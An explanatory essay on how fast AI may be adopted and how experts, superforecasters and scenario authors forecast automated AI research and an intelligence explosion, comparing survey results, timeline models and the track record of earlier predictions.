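An invention changes little until people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that widespread use of AI will take decades, as it did for earlier general-purpose technologies. They expect the development of useful products and their adoption to be much slower than progress in AI methods. In their main example, electricity, factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came roughly forty years later, after they had redesigned whole factories around many small motors.

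Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this holds even though hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots within a few years, because trying a tool is different from relying on it. In an August 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Developers often need people to use a product before they can improve it, so slow adoption can delay the next version. Companies that make self-driving cars, for example, had to collect experience on public roads, and could expand only as fast as they could show that the cars were safe. In fields where developers don't need this kind of experience, a century's worth of inventions could pile up in laboratories before anyone used them.

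Offices may adopt AI faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. An AI agent can use the same programs and documents as the employee it assists, so a firm may not have to rebuild much to use one. AI companies have adopted their own agents very quickly. Amodei adds that medicine is better than most fields at adopting new technology, because doctors and patients generally use effective drugs once the drugs are approved. Getting a drug to everybody is slower. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine needs factories, transport and somebody to give each injection.

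### What firms report so far

AI had shown little effect on the wider economy by early 2026. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

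The consultancy McKinsey found a similar gap in *The state of AI in 2026*. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% within a year. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

Neither survey tests what would happen if AI took over research, because for most of the period they cover, AI mainly helped office workers write and look things up. Firms also tend to invest in a new technology years before they see a return. But the surveys show that very capable models can exist for a while without much effect on the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

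Economists also disagree when they predict AI's effect on productivity growth from the tasks it can do. In estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite, Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points.

The executives in the first survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, a century of progress in a decade means productivity growth of about 12.5% a year, or more than 40% over three years.

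## Surveys and forecasts

The executives in that survey predicted the near future of their own firms. AI researchers and experienced forecasters have answered more direct questions about when AI will do AI research and whether progress will then accelerate. Their answers differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded.

### What AI researchers say in interviews

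*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people, then asked whether the researchers expected this or were sceptical of parts of it.

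Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts that such self-improvement would lead to explosive growth.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path for models to get very good at coding and then, with gradual improvements, at machine learning research. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. A PhD student doubted that current models could produce ideas that change the field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance.

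Company researchers and academics each have reasons to lean the way they do. A former company researcher described seeing objections to AI progress turn out false year after year, which academics see less directly. But AI companies attract people who already believe in the technology, and they have investors to impress. Academics face pressure towards skepticism, and one student said that people who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

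The interviews are also more useful for the reasons people gave than for the number who held each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and recruited others through recommendations and a training programme in AI safety.

### Larger surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date for the same 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

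AI Impacts also asked when it will be possible to automate every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2098, 56 years later than for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. This makes little sense, because such machines could also do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents may imagine a list of abstract tasks when asked about tasks, and a surgeon or a judge when asked about occupations. They can't have a settled belief about the date if a change in wording shifts their forecast this much.

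Analysing the answers adds more uncertainty. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement calls. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

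AI Impacts comes much closer to asking about an intelligence explosion when it asks researchers how likely the argument for technology speeding up more than tenfold is to be broadly correct. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. A majority of those who answered this question thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct. That majority includes people who chose "about even", and the question assumes that AI already does the research.

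In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. About 26% of the researchers thought this capability already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen.

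Yet 52% of the same researchers thought a fundamental breakthrough was still needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* puts the figure for superintelligence at almost 70%. Apparently, many researchers either don't expect self-improvement alone to get AI that far or use "self-improvement" to mean something fairly modest.

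### The chance of a threefold acceleration

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, contains the most precise question about acceleration. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that growth in two.

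The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They then considered a world in which AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, and the experts raised theirs to 20.5%. METR concludes that such evidence would settle most of the disagreement. That may be right, but it's strange that the experts' estimate barely changed. Perhaps the experts who expected an acceleration already assumed such systems would exist. With eight people, the median also depends only on the middle two answers.

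The two groups disagreed far more about the effects on the world. METR asked about events such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each of these events a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each one less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI. Some superforecasters doubted that even AGI would have such effects, because of physical barriers and human intervention.

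The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the study's figures, which come from only 18 people, to show how experts disagree about rapid acceleration. The deadline is getting close, since the last two-year period that could count is 2027 and 2028. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times. That estimate covers one company and uses a different measure, but it suggests that progress would have to speed up a good deal more very soon to reach a threefold acceleration.

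The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel, whose experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Here AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

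On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. Experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates since 2025.

Critics have objected to the panel's questions. An earlier round described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objects that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected less had no good option. Critics also pointed out that a guess about how others will vote isn't a probability that something will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute then revised its report,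 according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Dates for automated coding and research

Some of the best-known dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Two forecasters gave median dates of 2027 or 2028, with very wide ranges. Eli Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039 by one method and ended after 2050 by another. In May 2025 he moved one of his medians to 2029.

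In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later, which puts it somewhere between 2030 and 2033, counting from 2027 or 2028. Most of the shift came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and new evidence mattered less. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its dates slightly earlier.

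This update defines an "automated coder" as an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other for coding. A company with such an AI could still gain a lot from employing engineers, so the date forecast for an automated coder is not a forecast of when the company will dismiss them.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gives a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The company Apolo quotes this forecast on its blog. OpenAI's goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but companies often miss goals like this.

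Chan and colleagues reach a similar date by extrapolation. They estimate that METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do tasks that take an expert several months, which would include many AI research projects.

The result depends on the doubling time and on how reliable the system has to be. The table shows when the horizon would reach 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. It starts from METR's figures for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%).

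| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| 129 days | end of 2027 | late 2028 |
| 7 months | early 2029 | mid-2030 |

The forecast date for 50% success can shift by about a year between the low and high ends of the interval for its starting value. A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are much tidier than most research, and nobody knows how to convert a time horizon on tidy tasks into one on research. If a system needs a three-year horizon on tidy tasks before it can handle a three-month research project, that adds 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at the middle rate.

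### Reasons to expect slower progress

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away, partly because agents can't keep learning from experience as an employee does. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the physical world to plan with. Gary Marcus expects language models to remain unreliable on problems that differ from their training data.

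Karpathy's point about learning still has some support, since leading models in Epoch AI's board-game experiment did no better after 30 trials. But these objections are mainly about general intelligence. AI research happens on computers and is often quick to check, so AI might automate much of it without understanding the physical world very well.

Progress could also be fast without any sudden jump. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to study text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and over 70% by autumn 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most such tasks with 88 to 97% success by 2030. Success here means only minimally sufficient quality, and a worker who can't tell which 3 to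 12% of the tasks failed would still have to check them all.

*AI 2027* itself contains the closest thing to a forecast of centuries in days. By the end of the scenario, AI research runs 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI, which would fit a century of progress into about 15 days. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* shows what this might take. AI researchers could choose experiments that are 10 times as informative, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the mistakes that waste half of them, and run them on a twenty-fifth of the compute:

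10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500

Any one of these gains would be remarkable, and the scenario requires nearly all of them within months. The article also expresses doubt that AI can become superhuman at everything without feedback from the outside world. For example, Waymo's engineers didn't learn that their self-driving cars would honk at each other all night until the cars had filled a parking lot beside two apartment buildings.

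The factor of 2,500 applies only to AI research. It is relative to the pace people could reach at that stage without AI, when the easy ideas may be gone, so it doesn't mean 2,500 times today's pace.

### Why the dates are so far apart

The forecasts refer to very different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goal | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI can do research projects that take months | mid-2028 |
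| Clark, in Apolo | AI could build its successor without people | at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | about 2030 to 2033 (median) |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of its panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

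Forecast dates are generally later for more demanding events. Clark and the median panelist could both be right if AI learned to build AI in 2028 but took another twenty years to match good professionals in every other office job. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly after 2028, however, would find such a long gap hard to believe.

That expectation depends on whether the gains from AI compound. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking, because it could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical". CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, on a July 2025 workshop, describes a similar split. Some observers see AI's growing use in research as a step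 towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Forecasts also differ in their assumptions. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance of three years' progress in one year, assuming that AI already does all the research. The 20% in METR's pilot accounts for the chance that AI won't be doing all the research in time.

Many forecasters also don't trust benchmark trends to continue. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate were 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate,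 AI would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. So the experts either expected a sharp slowdown right after 2026 or, more likely, answered the two questions without comparing them.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark progress. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart while that survey was still open, and the model's 80% horizon had already nearly reached the experts' year-end forecast. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert on the same panel predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A comment below the article notes that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together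 solved three, so the jump was less impressive than it looks.

Forecasters were more clearly wrong about the mathematics olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of the gold-medal result it achieved in July 2025. People who followed the trend did better. A company researcher told Field and colleagues in 2025 that a 40-hour horizon might need five more doublings at four months each, which would mean reaching it in spring 2027. Reports of models reaching about 40 hours came in November 2026, though on a new set of tasks.

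Predictions about the use of AI have more often been too early than too late. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, AI's measured share of merged code at Anthropic was a little over 80%, and Google's latest figure is 75%. Amodei was roughly right about the size of the change but too optimistic about the timing, even at his own company.

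*AI 2027* places its main events in 2027, so it's too early to grade them. But its authors moved their coding forecast back by years within months of publishing it, and METR found that human researchers were still running the process at Anthropic in autumn 2026. The scenario was too fast by its authors' later estimates, though this is less obvious now than it seemed in December 2025.

### How much expert opinion can tell us

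Moving expert forecasts earlier to correct for these errors seems sensible for benchmark scores. It's much less clear whether forecasts of an acceleration in AI progress should also move earlier, because models can score very well on coding tests and still fail at choosing experiments, and the forecasters may have been wrong only about test scores.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice forecasting automated AI research. AI researchers know the technology better than superforecasters do, but training models doesn't teach them how much a field speeds up when its workforce multiplies.

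Medians also hide how much the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. In METR's pilot, participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

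The surveys are still good evidence that informed people take a large acceleration seriously, and that few of them consider it certain. An estimate of 8% or 20% is far too high to ignore, but the difference between them means little when they come from 18 people. There is even less evidence about a century of progress in ten days, because none of these surveys covered an acceleration by a factor in the thousands. AI Impacts asked about progress more than ten times as fast, and METR asked about threefold and tenfold accelerations.
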